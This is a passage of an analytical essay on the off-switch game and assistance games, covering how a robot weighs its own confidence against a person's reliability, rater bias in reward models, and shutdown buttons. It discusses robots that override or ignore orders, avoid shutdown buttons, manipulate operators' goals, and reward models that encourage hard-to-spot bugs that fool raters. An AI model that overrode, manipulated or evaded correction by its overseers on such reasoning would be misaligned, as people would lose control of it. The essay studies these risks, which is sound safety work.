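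They then tested the assistant with 16 people. After a practice build, each person built the same house four more times in random order: alone, with the new assistant, with an imitation-trained assistant, and with an expert human. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, people gave the new assistant 3.1, the imitation-trained one 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than when they built alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If someone removed one or two blocks from a wall that the assistant had built too high, it would remove the rest of the extra blocks.

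The experiment provides evidence that a model of some people's behaviour can help an assistant work with others. An assistant trained using a model of how five people build houses in a game helped 16 other people build houses it had never seen. But everyone was playing the same game, so the experiment doesn't show that someone's habits with blocks would help an assistant interpret her choices about money or medicine.

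The researchers chose the house in the blueprint, so a builder may put a block in the wrong place but cannot be wrong about which house she ought to want. Errors of that second kind matter most to a robot deciding whether to obey. The researchers also assumed that she wants to build the house they chose. If she would rather finish early and collect her $20 gift card, the model would treat her shortcuts as building errors.

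One failed variant is relevant to the off switch. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard learning method, which produced an assistant that did almost nothing, because most of its early attempts at building were wrong. To encourage it to build, they then rewarded it only for its own blocks. It helped slightly more, but they warn that this change could be dangerous. An assistant that gets credit only for its own work may have a reason to stop the person from acting so that it can do the work itself. The full method gives both players the same reward, as the off-switch game does.

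### Ratings as evidence of value

Developers of language models cannot display a blueprint of a good answer. For reinforcement learning from human feedback, they use raters' choices to train a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a score. To turn choices into scores they commonly use the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Here r is the score. The formula is noisy rationality with two options and a noise level of 1, so it is a planner. It implies that the rater responds only to how good the answers are, that her errors are all random, and that she is equally reliable about poetry and pharmacology. Training adjusts the scores to fit her choices but never adjusts the planner.

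Any consistent error by the raters ends up in the scores, because the formula has no separate term for it. Suppose that raters who see two equally good answers pick the longer one 60 per cent of the time. The log odds are about 0.4, so the reward model learns to score the longer answer about 0.4 points higher. Collecting more ratings makes this estimate more precise but does not remove the error. The uncertainty in the 60 per cent figure falls from about 5 percentage points with 100 comparisons to about half a percentage point with 10,000. Xing's proof that a leaning and a value can produce the same ratings applies here. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters have no leanings, so it treats their preference for longer answers as a value.

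The harm from raters' bias depends on what they favour. Suppose that answers vary independently in quality and in length, and that the reward model gives a typical difference in length 0.4 times as much weight as a typical difference in quality. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will on average be almost one standard deviation longer than a typical answer. Its quality will be about 2.3 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.5 if the answers had been judged perfectly on quality alone. That loss is tolerable, so a bias towards length alone would do little harm.

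The problem is worse when raters cannot see what is wrong. Suppose one program looks polished but has a serious bug, and another is plain but correct. One rater in five notices the bug and always chooses the correct program. The others choose the polished one 73 per cent of the time. Raters therefore choose the buggy program in 58 per cent of comparisons, and it scores about a third of a point higher. Training on that score encourages an assistant to write programs whose bugs are hard to see. Laidlaw and colleagues make this one of their main objections to human feedback. Citing work by Lang and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, they note that raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful actions, which rewards an assistant for deceiving or manipulating them. They also object that raters usually judge one response at a time, so an assistant gains little by asking what the person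 meant.

They propose training language models on assigned goals instead. A developer would write a large collection of tasks. One language model would play a person who wants a task done, and another, which can see the task description, would judge whether the assistant did it. For programming, the goal could be to pass a set of tests that the simulated person cannot see. The assistant would then have an incentive to look for bugs even if the person would never notice them. Their Minecraft results do not show that this would work better than human feedback, because they compared their assistant with one trained by imitation, not one trained on ratings. The method would also still depend on an assumption about human error, now built into the language model that plays the person, and the judging model may be biased.

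A developer can use tests with known answers to measure how often raters go wrong, and in which direction. To apply those measurements to other questions, the developer has to assume that raters make the same errors when there is no known answer.

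## How a wrong estimate of human reliability changes one decision to defer

Suppose a developer gives a robot a single figure for how often its owner is right. In the off-switch game, the robot compares this figure with its confidence in its own judgement. An error in the figure matters only if it changes the result of the comparison, in which case the robot either obeys her when it should have acted or overrides her when it should have waited.

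### Her accuracy against the robot's confidence

In the earlier two-outcome example, the action is worth +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. Here the person is right with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. We assume p is at least one half, so the robot's best alternative to waiting is to act.

If the robot waits, the action goes ahead in two cases. Either it is good and she rightly allows it, which has probability pq, or it is bad and she wrongly allows it, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). In all other cases the result is zero. Waiting is therefore worth

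pq − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − 1.

Acting is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the action is good. Waiting is worth p + q − 1, where q is the probability that the person judges the action correctly. The deference incentive is the value of waiting minus the value of acting, Δ = q − p, so the robot loses nothing by waiting exactly when q is at least p. With p = 0.8, acting yields 0.6. Waiting yields 0.7 if the person is right 90 per cent of the time and 0.5 if the person is right 70 per cent of the time.

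Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time is not worth consulting when the action is good 80 per cent of the time. A person who approved everything would be right 80 per cent of the time, and waiting for her would be the same as acting without asking, so a person has to be right more often than that to be worth waiting for.

When the two stakes are equal, as here, the rule also covers someone who judges good actions more accurately than bad ones, as long as q is her overall accuracy. For example, the lightning that spares the robot 80 per cent of the time is "right" in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of cases. This gives Δ = 0.68 − 0.80 = −0.12, the same figure as before.

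### The cost of misjudging her

The robot has to act on its estimate of q, which may be wrong. With p = 0.8, the possibilities are:

| Her real accuracy | The robot's estimate | What the robot does | What it gets | What it could have got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Waits | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | Acts | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | Waits | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Acts | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A mistaken estimate of her accuracy causes a loss only if the estimate and her real accuracy are on opposite sides of p. The loss is then the distance between p and her real accuracy, however far off the estimate is. If p is 0.8 and her real accuracy is 0.99, a robot that estimates 0.81 waits, as it should, and loses nothing. A robot that estimates 0.79 acts and loses 0.19.

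If the robot underestimates her reliability, it loses at most 1 − p, which is 0.2 here, and it loses that much only if she is always right. If it overestimates her, it loses 0.3 when she chooses at random, and more when she tends to choose wrongly. The gap widens as the robot becomes more confident. At p = 0.99, it loses 0.01 by ignoring a perfect judge and 0.49 by obeying someone who chooses at random. By its own estimate, a very confident robot therefore has little to gain from deferring and a lot to lose.

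That calculation is only as accurate as the robot's estimate of p. Suppose the robot estimates p at 0.95, but actions of this kind turn out well only 80 per cent of the time. Even though it has correctly estimated that she is right 90 per cent of the time, it acts and gets 0.6 on average, when waiting would have brought 0.7. A designer worried about this could fix the robot's estimate of q at 1 so that it always waits, but it would then lose p − q on average whenever she really is the worse judge.

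Uncertainty about q does not affect a one-off decision, because the value of waiting rises linearly with q and so depends only on the average of q. A robot that thinks she is equally likely to be right 95 or 60 per cent of the time treats her as if she were right 77.5 per cent of the time, so it acts instead of waiting.

### Stakes of different sizes

Real stakes vary, and people usually judge large ones better than small ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this by giving the robot a normally distributed belief about the action's value U, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They prove that

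Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(correction).

A correction is a decision by the person that goes against the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so a correction means she switches it off. The second term is the value that would be lost if corrections came at that rate but at random.

In the first term, π′(U) is the slope of her policy, which is how much more likely she becomes to allow an action for each unit increase in its value to her. For a normal belief, the average slope times σ² equals the covariance between her decision and U. The formula therefore splits Δ in the same way as the earlier example, where her judgement contributed 0.32 and random stopping would have lost 0.12. The formula also implies that the robot should never wait if, on average, she becomes less likely to allow an action as its value to her increases.

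For a noisily rational person, the slope is π(1 − π)/β. As the noise level β rises, her policy flattens and she makes more corrections that have little to do with U. The table gives the two terms for an action the robot expects to be worth 1.

| Spread σ | Noise level β | Contribution of her judgement | Cost of random corrections | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.242 | 0.159 | +0.083 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.240 | 0.181 | +0.059 |
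| 1 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.178 | 0.303 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.562 | 0.352 | +0.210 |

With σ = 1, the robot should defer to her at a noise level of 0.25 and override her at a noise level of 1. In the last row, her noise level is still 1, but the robot is less sure of the action's value, so it should defer again. She makes corrections more often, and they are worth more, because more of the possible actions are very good or very bad and she rarely misjudges those.

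The sign changes at exactly β = σ²/(2|μ|), and the simple rule explains why. When the action is worth either +u or −u, the odds that it is worth +u are e^(2μu/σ²) to 1 under the robot's belief, and the odds that she decides correctly are e^(u/β) to 1. These odds are equal when β = σ²/(2μ), whatever the size of the stake u. With μ = σ = 1 and a stake of 1, the robot is right 88 per cent of the time. She matches that at β = 0.5, but at β = 1 she is right only 73 per cent of the time. With a stake of 3 and β still at 1, she is right 95 per cent of the time, but the robot is right 99.8 per cent of the time. At β = 1 she is therefore less likely than the robot to be right at every stake.

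If μ is zero, there is no such threshold. The robot has no idea whether to act, so waiting is worthwhile if her decision has any link to her interests, however noisy that decision is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They say it would be irresponsible to show her a big red off switch, because the car is nearly certain that it should keep driving and her decisions have little to do with safety. This is easy to agree with because everyone already knows how well toddlers judge traffic, and the car did not have to infer it from the toddler's behavior.

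### When an error in the noise level cancels out

Restating every value in pence instead of pounds would make μ, σ, β and Δ 100 times larger and leave the sign of Δ unchanged. The threshold, σ²/(2|μ|), would also become 100 times larger.

A robot that learns everything from a person's choices can misjudge her noise level and still decide correctly whether to defer, because those choices reveal only the ratio of value to noise. Suppose that μ, σ and β are all 5, but the robot assumes that β is 1. It will then infer that μ and σ are also 1. It calculates a Δ of −0.125 instead of about −0.63, but both are negative, so it correctly decides not to defer.

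The protection disappears when the robot learns the scale of value from something other than her choices. A robot might learn from her decisions about the dishes that her noise level is 0.5, and from medical records that its medical suggestions are worth 10 to her on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The threshold for deferring is then a noise level of 5, so the robot defers and expects to gain about 0.8. If her noise level for medical decisions is actually 10, deferring loses about 1.25 on average.

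A fixed cost of asking also makes the scale of the payoffs matter. In the two-outcome example, if each question costs c, the robot should ask only when q is at least p + c. With p = 0.8 and c = 0.15, she has to be right 95 per cent of the time, and if c is above 0.2, even a perfect judge is not worth asking. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, point out that preferences between pairs of options have no absolute scale, so they have to define the cost of a message relative to the value of leaving things as they are. They prove that with any such cost, a robot that is certain of her preferences never defers, even if she is perfectly rational. They advise people who value the off switch not to penalise the robot for asking.

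### Three verdicts from one record

A robot cannot estimate q from a record of its owner's decisions alone. The household robot's record shows that its owner allowed it to wash the dishes and stopped it from throwing away her post and from calling a doctor. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate decompositions that fit any such record. Combined with the off-switch theorems, each decomposition gives a different instruction about when to defer. This conclusion is derived from the two sets of published results, and neither paper states it.

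Suppose the robot predicts from the record that she will allow its next proposal with probability 0.8. All three pairs of planner and reward function give that same probability.

| Explanation of the record | How often she is right | Value of waiting | Best value without her | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy pair | Always | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Indifferent pair | There is no right answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
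| Reward-minimising pair | Never | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

Under the greedy pair, whatever she does is best for her, so the robot should always defer. It gains by deferring whenever it is unsure what she will decide.

Under the indifferent pair, her decision doesn't depend on her interests. The pair also gives everything a value of zero, so the robot has no reason to prefer any of its options. But the same planner fits the record equally well with any other reward function. If the robot used that planner and had its own grounds for thinking that the action was good with probability 0.8, it would treat her decision as no more informative than a lightning strike, and Δ would be −0.12.

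Under the reward-minimising pair, she always does what is worst for her, so the robot should do the opposite of what it expects her to choose. It would leave the dishes dirty, throw away her post and call the doctor. Most people would approve of calling the doctor, but the robot would do it for the same reason as the other two.

The same three cases appear in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), which considers an agent that defends a computer network and can ask a person which of two moves to make against an attacker. If the person always picks the better move for the defender, the agent has an incentive to ask whenever it is unsure which move that is. If she picks at random, asking is never better than deciding alone. If she always picks the worse move, the agent should never ask. The paper treats these as three kinds of supervisor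 a designer might have in mind, but the household robot has a single supervisor whose record is consistent with all three.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) leaves the same gap in its conditions. It argues that an agent has a reason to avoid human intervention if it treats its goal as settled and sees intervention as mere interference. It exempts an agent with well-founded uncertainty about its goal and a correct model of people as the source of that goal. But the greedy and reward-minimising pairs both make a person's behaviour depend on what she values, and the record of that behaviour cannot show which pair is correct.

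The position is better than the table suggests if the robot knows nothing about her interests except through her decisions. Let a be the probability that she will allow the proposal, and let q be the probability that her decision is right, whichever decision it is. Waiting is then worth a(2q − 1) and acting is worth (2a − 1)(2q − 1), so that

Δ = (2q − 1) × the smaller of a and 1 − a.

This is never negative as long as q is at least one half. With a = 0.8 and q = 0.55, Δ is +0.02. The robot's only evidence that the action is good is that she would probably approve of it, so doubt about her judgement weakens the case for acting as much as the case for deferring. If the robot had separate evidence that the action was good with probability 0.8, the same q would give Δ = −0.25.

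So a robot that thinks her judgement is poor will override her only if it has another source of information about what is good for her, or believes she is wrong more often than right. Useful assistants will usually have other sources. For example, a robot that knows some medicine has its own view about chest pain, and people would most want it to have an independent view in cases like this.

### Summarising a fallible person in a few numbers

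Wängberg and colleagues wanted a version of the game that did not depend on normal beliefs or noisy rationality. They describe the situation with five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and the probability that she decides correctly in each of those cases. If acting is the robot's best alternative, their approach makes Δ the harm that her correct vetoes prevent minus the benefit that her mistaken ones block. (One term in their theorem is misprinted, but the proof has it right.)

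When failure would do much more harm than success would do good, comparing q with p can give the wrong answer about whether to defer. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability p = 0.8 and −3 otherwise, and the human judges it correctly with probability q = 0.7, whether it is good or bad. Her correct vetoes prevent 0.2 × 0.7 × 3 = 0.42 of harm on average, and her mistaken ones block 0.8 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.24 of benefit. The net gain from deferring, Δ, is +0.18, so the robot should wait for her even though she is right less often than it is.

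Five numbers are not enough for every kind of person, although Wängberg and colleagues say their analysis allows for any pattern of errors. Multiplying a person's accuracy by the average stake gives the right answer only if her accuracy does not depend on the size of the stake, both among good actions and among bad ones. A noisily rational person makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. For μ = σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the exact Δ is zero, but the five numbers give about −0.09. A robot that used them would start to override her at a noise level of about 0.25, half the correct threshold.

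Dable-Heath and colleagues go further and reduce the original game to two probabilities, that the action is good and that the person is rational. They argue that the outcome depends only on which options are better, not on how much better they are. The example with −3 shows that this is not true in general, since the two probabilities would be 0.8 and 0.7 and the robot would wrongly act. But the reduction does give the right decision when the robot's belief is normally distributed and the person is noisily rational, because the same party is then the better judge whatever the size of the stakes.

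Dable-Heath and colleagues also find that the pattern can reverse when there are two robots, with one becoming more willing to accept supervision as the supervisor becomes less rational. This can happen, under some conditions, when the robots are unsure whether they are in a game where each one's best move depends on what the other does, as in rock-paper-scissors. The researchers call this result counterintuitive and do not offer a simple explanation. A designer therefore cannot assume that a more rational supervisor will always make a group of robots more willing to defer.

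### Learning her preferences before the decision

In their game, Wängberg and colleagues treat a person who errs as a rational player who momentarily has the opposite utility function. Benavoli and colleagues object that this is an artificial model of human error. The artificiality doesn't affect the calculation when there are only two options, because choosing the worse one is the same as minimising utility. Benavoli and colleagues' more important objection is that the robot never learns anything about what the person wants, although learning this is the purpose of an assistance game.

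In this version of the game, the person first chooses between pairs of options, and the robot uses her choices to estimate how much she values a new option and the existing one. The robot knows how noisy her choices are. It then adopts the new option, keeps the existing one or lets her decide. As in the original game, the robot defers to a fallible person only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and even then it may not defer.

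A later and longer version, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, tests this in 1,000 simulations. In each, the robot receives 30 noisy preferences and estimates the person's utility function by one of four methods. Three methods track the uncertainty of the estimate and lead to similar decisions. The fourth produces a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, and a robot that uses it never defers. Its p is always 1, so under the simple rule anyone who ever makes a mistake is too unreliable to defer to. A better estimate of her reliability would not change this robot's decision unless she turned out to be perfect, and even then the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

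The paper also identifies a way a robot could underestimate her reliability. Some options are hard to compare, such as a better-paid job and one closer to family. A person who has to pick one may choose differently on different days. A robot that assumes she can always rank her options will treat the reversals as noise and conclude that she chooses badly. She may know exactly what she values about each job but have no ranking of the two. Letting her answer that she cannot choose would remove this source of error.

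### Overruling a person who makes no mistakes

A robot can have a reason to overrule a person even when it knows she is perfectly rational. In the file-deletion example of Garber and colleagues, the person cannot see whether the assistant's code suits the old operating system or the new one. If the assistant always asks, she does best to say yes on the new system and no on the old one. Her answers are then always right when the code suits the new system and always wrong when it suits the old one, so her q is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, even though she reasons perfectly in both.

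In the comparison with p, q measures how well her answers match her interests in the cases where the robot asks. This depends on what she can see as well as how well she thinks, so a robot that scored her answers against the results could easily mistake missing information for poor judgement. The mistake matters because the two problems have different remedies. If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had written, she would decide correctly every time and the average payoff would be 2, compared with 1.75 under the best plan without that message.

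Giving her more information about her own side of the problem can have the opposite effect. In another of their examples, her system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, with equal probability. The assistant has written code of type A or type B, also with equal probability, and the payoffs for running it are:

| Her system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

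If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the pair does best when the assistant always asks and she says yes only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should ask only about type B, which she will now allow on versions 1.1 and 2.0. It should run type A without asking, because if it asked, she would say no on version 1.0, losing the +1 there, and yes on version 1.1, which would not prevent the −2. The average payoff rises to 1.33, and the assistant consults her half as often.

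Limited communication can backfire in the same way. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can tell her everything it has seen, it loses nothing by always deferring. But letting it send a somewhat longer message that still can't include everything can make it defer less. They do not know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. Their results also assume that both sides know the structure of the game and follow the best joint plan, which is a demanding assumption for someone deciding whether to let a program delete her files.

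In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), only the person knows what she wants, and only the AI knows how good its proposals tend to be. The AI chooses whether to act or ask, and she chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. She therefore has to choose without knowing the AI's p. If it acts without asking, she cannot tell from that alone whether it had good reason to be confident or had underestimated her.

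## What happens when reliability is learned from the orders themselves

A robot that works with the same person for months can use each order she gives to revise its estimate of how often she is right. But it also uses those orders to judge its own proposals, and when she tells it to stop, either the proposal was bad or she was wrong about it.

### One order, two explanations

Suppose a robot is 80 per cent confident that an action is good. It thinks the person is equally likely to be reliable, judging 95 per cent of actions correctly, or to be choosing at random. The person then tells it to stop. The action could be good or bad, and the person could be reliable or choosing at random, so four situations could have led to the order.

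| The action | The person | Probability before the order | Chance that she says stop | Probability after the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Reliable | 40% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Good | Random | 40% | 50% | 54.8% |
| Bad | Reliable | 10% | 95% | 26.0% |
| Bad | Random | 10% | 50% | 13.7% |

The robot is now about 60 per cent confident in the action and just over 68 per cent confident that she chooses at random. If it had known that she was reliable, the same order would have cut its confidence in the action to 17 per cent. Instead, it still considers the action more likely to be good than bad, so it will go ahead if it is free to choose after hearing the order. Its estimate of her accuracy has also fallen, from 72.5 to 64 per cent, which is further below the 80 per cent at which waiting for her would become worthwhile.

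All of this is reasonable if the 80 per cent is well founded. A reliable person would rarely stop an action that is probably good, whereas someone choosing at random would stop it half the time.

Suppose the robot proposes a new action every day, with 80 per cent confidence that it is good, and a person orders it to proceed or stop. The person is reliable, but only 40 per cent of the actions are good. She stops 5 per cent of the good ones and 95 per cent of the bad ones, or 59 per cent overall. The robot expects a reliable person to stop it 23 per cent of the time and a random one 50 per cent of the time, so her record looks much more like a random person's. After 20 orders, 12 of them to stop, the robot puts the odds that she is random at about 350 to 1. After 100 orders in similar proportions, the odds are more than a trillion to one.

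The robot's error about its own actions has led it to a false belief about her competence, so it now ignores her. If good actions are worth +1 and bad ones −1, it expects to gain 0.6 per action on average but actually loses 0.2. Obeying her would have gained 0.35.

These numbers are invented, and a smaller error would do less damage. The robot would eventually recognise that she was reliable as long as at least about two thirds of its actions were good. Below that level, more orders would only make it more confident in the wrong answer, because neither of the explanations it considers allows for its own overconfidence.

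A designer could add that possibility, but the robot could not tell from the orders alone whether it was true. If 80 per cent of the actions are good, someone who judges them correctly only 35 per cent of the time also says stop 59 per cent of the time. To tell her apart from the reliable person, the robot would need evidence other than her orders of how some of the actions turned out and whether she was glad of it.

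Recent versions of the off-switch game mostly avoid this difficulty by assumption. Benavoli and colleagues assume that both players know the person's noise level and the robot's starting beliefs, and leave repeated play and wrong starting beliefs to later work. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* studies repeated rounds in which the AI learns the person's values mainly from her corrections. But the paper assumes that she always makes the best correction she can, given what she believes, so the AI never has to estimate her reliability.

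In that game, the AI learns whether the person would have stepped in only on rounds when it asks. When it acts alone, it sees what happened but not how much she minded. This would make the overconfident robot's problem worse, because once it has decided that someone is unreliable, it has no reason to ask her again and so gives up the evidence that could change its mind.

### When the best robot disobeys

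*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns what a person wants from a series of orders. In each round there are several possible actions, each with numerical features, such as the caffeine, sugar and milk in a drink. An action's value to the person is a weighted sum of its features, and only she knows the weights. She orders one of the actions, and the robot then does whatever it thinks best, which may be something else. One round does not affect the next, so the robot never has to experiment. She is noisily rational, and the robot treats her noise level as known.

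Milli and colleagues define this robot's *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward it earns compared with a robot that always obeys. The optimal robot averages over all the weights she might have, counting those that make her orders more probable more heavily. They prove that its autonomy advantage is never negative on average, and that the robot obeys every order if and only if she is perfectly rational.

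If the human never errs, her order is the best action under every set of weights that fits her orders so far, so the robot cannot expect to improve on it. If she sometimes errs, the robot eventually learns her weights well enough to recognise her errors, and then follows only the orders that are best for her. A self-driving car of this kind would let its owner take over in the snow but would stop a child from switching to manual driving by accident.

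A simulation of the game used ten actions, ten features and a noise level of β = 2, with the weights and features drawn at random from a normal distribution. As the robot learned, its advantage rose towards the maximum, and its obedience fell until it followed only the person's best orders. The eventual gain was larger with noisier people, who made more mistakes for the robot to correct, but it took longer to reach because their orders revealed less about the weights.

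The proof, however, requires the robot's probabilities to be correct.

### When the assumed noise level is wrong

The simulated robot used *maximum likelihood* instead of calculating the full average. It picked the single set of weights that made her orders most probable and ignored any prior belief about what she might want. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot acts the same whatever noise level it assumes. An error in that level cancels out, as it can in a single decision to defer, because the robot can learn only the ratio of value to noise from her orders.

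The optimal robot has no such protection, because it combines orders with a prior belief, and the noise level it assumes, β, determines how much the orders count. Suppose it starts out believing there is an 80 per cent chance that a woman prefers tea to coffee by one unit and a 20 per cent chance that she prefers coffee by one unit. She orders coffee. If the robot assumes β = 0.5, the order is 7.4 times as likely from someone who prefers coffee, so the probability that she prefers it rises to 65 per cent and the robot makes coffee. If it assumes β = 1, the order is only 2.7 times as likely, so the probability rises to 40 per cent and the robot makes tea, whereas a maximum-likelihood robot would make coffee in both cases.

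The overconfident robot went wrong for a related reason, since its 80 per cent did not come from her orders either. Discarding such prior opinions is a crude remedy, because the robot then cannot use the knowledge that hardly anyone wants salt in coffee. The result also covers only one kind of mistake, assuming the wrong noise level for someone who really is noisily rational, and Milli and colleagues accept that real people are not.

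A maximum-likelihood robot tends to be obedient at the start. It will follow the first order if any robot that acts on an estimate of the weights would, so it refuses only an order that no weights could justify. Suppose three cups of coffee differ only in having one, two or three spoons of sugar. In this model, someone who likes sugar wants three spoons and someone who dislikes it wants one. The robot will therefore refuse an order for two, even though many people take two sugars.

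### Features the robot does not know about

Milli and colleagues next gave the robot the wrong list of features. When the list included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the right list and still reached the maximum advantage. When features were missing, it obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed.

A woman who orders decaffeinated coffee every evening and ordinary coffee every morning looks erratic to a robot that does not track caffeine. The robot has to attribute to noise whatever it cannot explain by her goals. Extra features give it more ways to explain an order, so Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few.

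They also propose a trial period in which the robot can discover that its model is wrong. In their simulation, the robot obeys the first ten orders whatever it thinks of them. After each one, it checks whether a maximum-likelihood robot that had seen only that order would have followed it. If the model is adequate, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is no too often, the robot concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. Robots with the trial period did better than those without it when the model lacked relevant features, and just as well when it included them all.

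The test is better at catching large omissions than small ones. A robot that tracks only one feature can justify only two of the ten actions, the ones with the most and the least of that feature, so it will fail to explain many of her orders and will stay obedient. But with ten actions and randomly drawn features, nine features are enough to make any action the best under some set of weights. A robot that lacks one of the ten features therefore always passes the test, even if the missing feature is the one she cares about most.

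Carey describes another way a robot could pass the trial. Suppose the robot uses the same label for a good action and a bad one, cannot tell them apart, and always performs the bad one. During the trial, the person chooses the good action every time, and the robot predicts her choices perfectly. After the trial, it repeats the bad action indefinitely. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every later order to shut down.

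*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes a more gradual safeguard from earlier work, in which robots give less weight to corrections that their current hypotheses explain poorly. This keeps a robot from drawing wild conclusions from a correction it does not understand. But those corrections may be the best evidence that its hypotheses are wrong. The safeguard also limits only what the robot learns from a correction and does not ensure that the robot obeys it.

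### A fault that no order can reach

In Carey's main example, the error is in the robot's reward function. The robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 if a quantity θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. The person knows θ, and the robot can learn about it from her orders. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, in which case the robot values the risky path at +54 when θ is 1. The robot does not know that this error is possible.

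The faulty robot values the risky path at either 2 or 54, and both are better than 1, so nothing she could tell it about θ would change its decision. This is true even though the robot updates on what she tells it and is uncertain about θ, as it should be according to the off-switch game. In one game in 20, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. Those games lower the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders she gives.

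Adding a stop button partway along the risky path does not help. The robot assumes that she picks the best action more than 99 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses at random. Stopping is never best under the robot's reward function, so the robot can explain a stop order only as one of her rare mistakes, and it carries on. The robot's high confidence in her judgement does not protect her, because it uses its faulty reward function to work out which actions count as good judgement.

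Carey then builds obedience in, with a rule that the robot shuts down whenever she tells it to at the button. She can now order the safe path and press stop if the robot takes the other one. She gets 1 in the 90 per cent of cases where the robot works and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. (She could do better still by letting it take the risky path when she knows that θ is 0.)

The failure in this game does not come from a wrong estimate of the person's reliability. Carey says that trivial changes to the game would produce the same failure from a wrong prior, and related failures from a wrong discount rate. He argues more broadly that people want a shutdown button for when everything else has failed, so it should work even if the designers got the prior, the reward function or the list of actions wrong.

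### Changing the person instead of obeying her

If a person often fails to get what she wants, a robot that serves her goals can do more than ignore her orders. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a robot that can either leave her policy alone or replace it with one that perfectly pursues a reward function the robot chooses. If she is at all irrational, making her pursue her own goals perfectly scores higher, by those goals, than leaving her alone. They present this as the darker side of Milli and colleagues' case for disobedience, since a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her.

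Being rational does not fully protect her either. Suppose a rational woman's goals are so hard to achieve that she can score only 50 points by them. The robot could give her an easier goal, by which she would score 100 points while still scoring 49.6 by her original goals. If the robot gives just 1 per cent probability to the new goal being the one that counts, changing her goals has an expected value of 0.99 × 49.6 + 0.01 × 100 = 50.1, slightly more than leaving her alone.

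Most people would object that she has a right to her own mind. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. By their definition, a robot that fails to make her perfectly rational also overrides her goals. A reward function could include her wish to make her own choices, which would count against the change, but the robot would first have to learn about that wish.

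Concern for human welfare may not remove the incentive. *The Veto Variable* considers a system that aims to maximize the total welfare of a population, only a few of whom can intervene. If eight people oversee a system that serves eight million, and everyone's welfare counts equally, reducing the overseers' welfare to nothing lowers the total by only a millionth. The argument applies to a system that sees no value in being corrected, such as the overconfident robot once it has stopped valuing the person's corrections.

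*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives an example in which a wrong belief about the person makes manipulation harmful. An operator wants one of three options. The system can manipulate her first, which may distort what she asks for, and then choose an option itself. If it is confident that it knows how manipulation distorts her request, it expects to do best by manipulating her and then reversing the distortion. If manipulation affects her differently, the system reverses the wrong distortion and averages −2/3. A system that leaves her alone and does as she asks gets 2/3 regardless of how manipulation would affect her.

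### What built-in obedience costs

The table uses the overconfident robot's numbers to roughly compare a robot that learns when to defer with one that always obeys. It gives the average value per action once the learner has settled on an estimate of the person's reliability, assuming that she keeps giving orders.

| The person | Share of actions that are good | Learned deference | Built-in obedience |
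|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 80%, as the robot believes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Random | 80%, as the robot believes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Reliable | 40% | −0.20 | 0.35 |
| Random | 40% | −0.20 | −0.10 |

Built-in obedience loses in only one of the four cases, where the robot is right about its actions and the person is guessing. The learner loses in both cases where the robot is wrong about its actions. If the person is equally likely to be reliable or random, a designer should prefer built-in obedience when the chance that the robot is overconfident in this way exceeds about 32 per cent. The threshold would change with other numbers, and someone who has tested a robot thoroughly could reasonably put the chance well below it. Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to decide when to obey, but to err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

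Building in obedience is also harder than adding a single rule. In a later version of Carey's game, the robot can avoid the button, and a faulty one does so because it expects to lose reward by being stopped. Carey tries rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a robot that works properly shuts itself down, and the game is worth nothing. If the reward equals what the robot would otherwise have earned on reaching the button, small incentives decide what it does. It accepts the button if avoiding it carries any penalty at all, and avoids it if doing so brings a small gain, for instance from reusing the button's parts. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a robot with a slight incentive to keep it.

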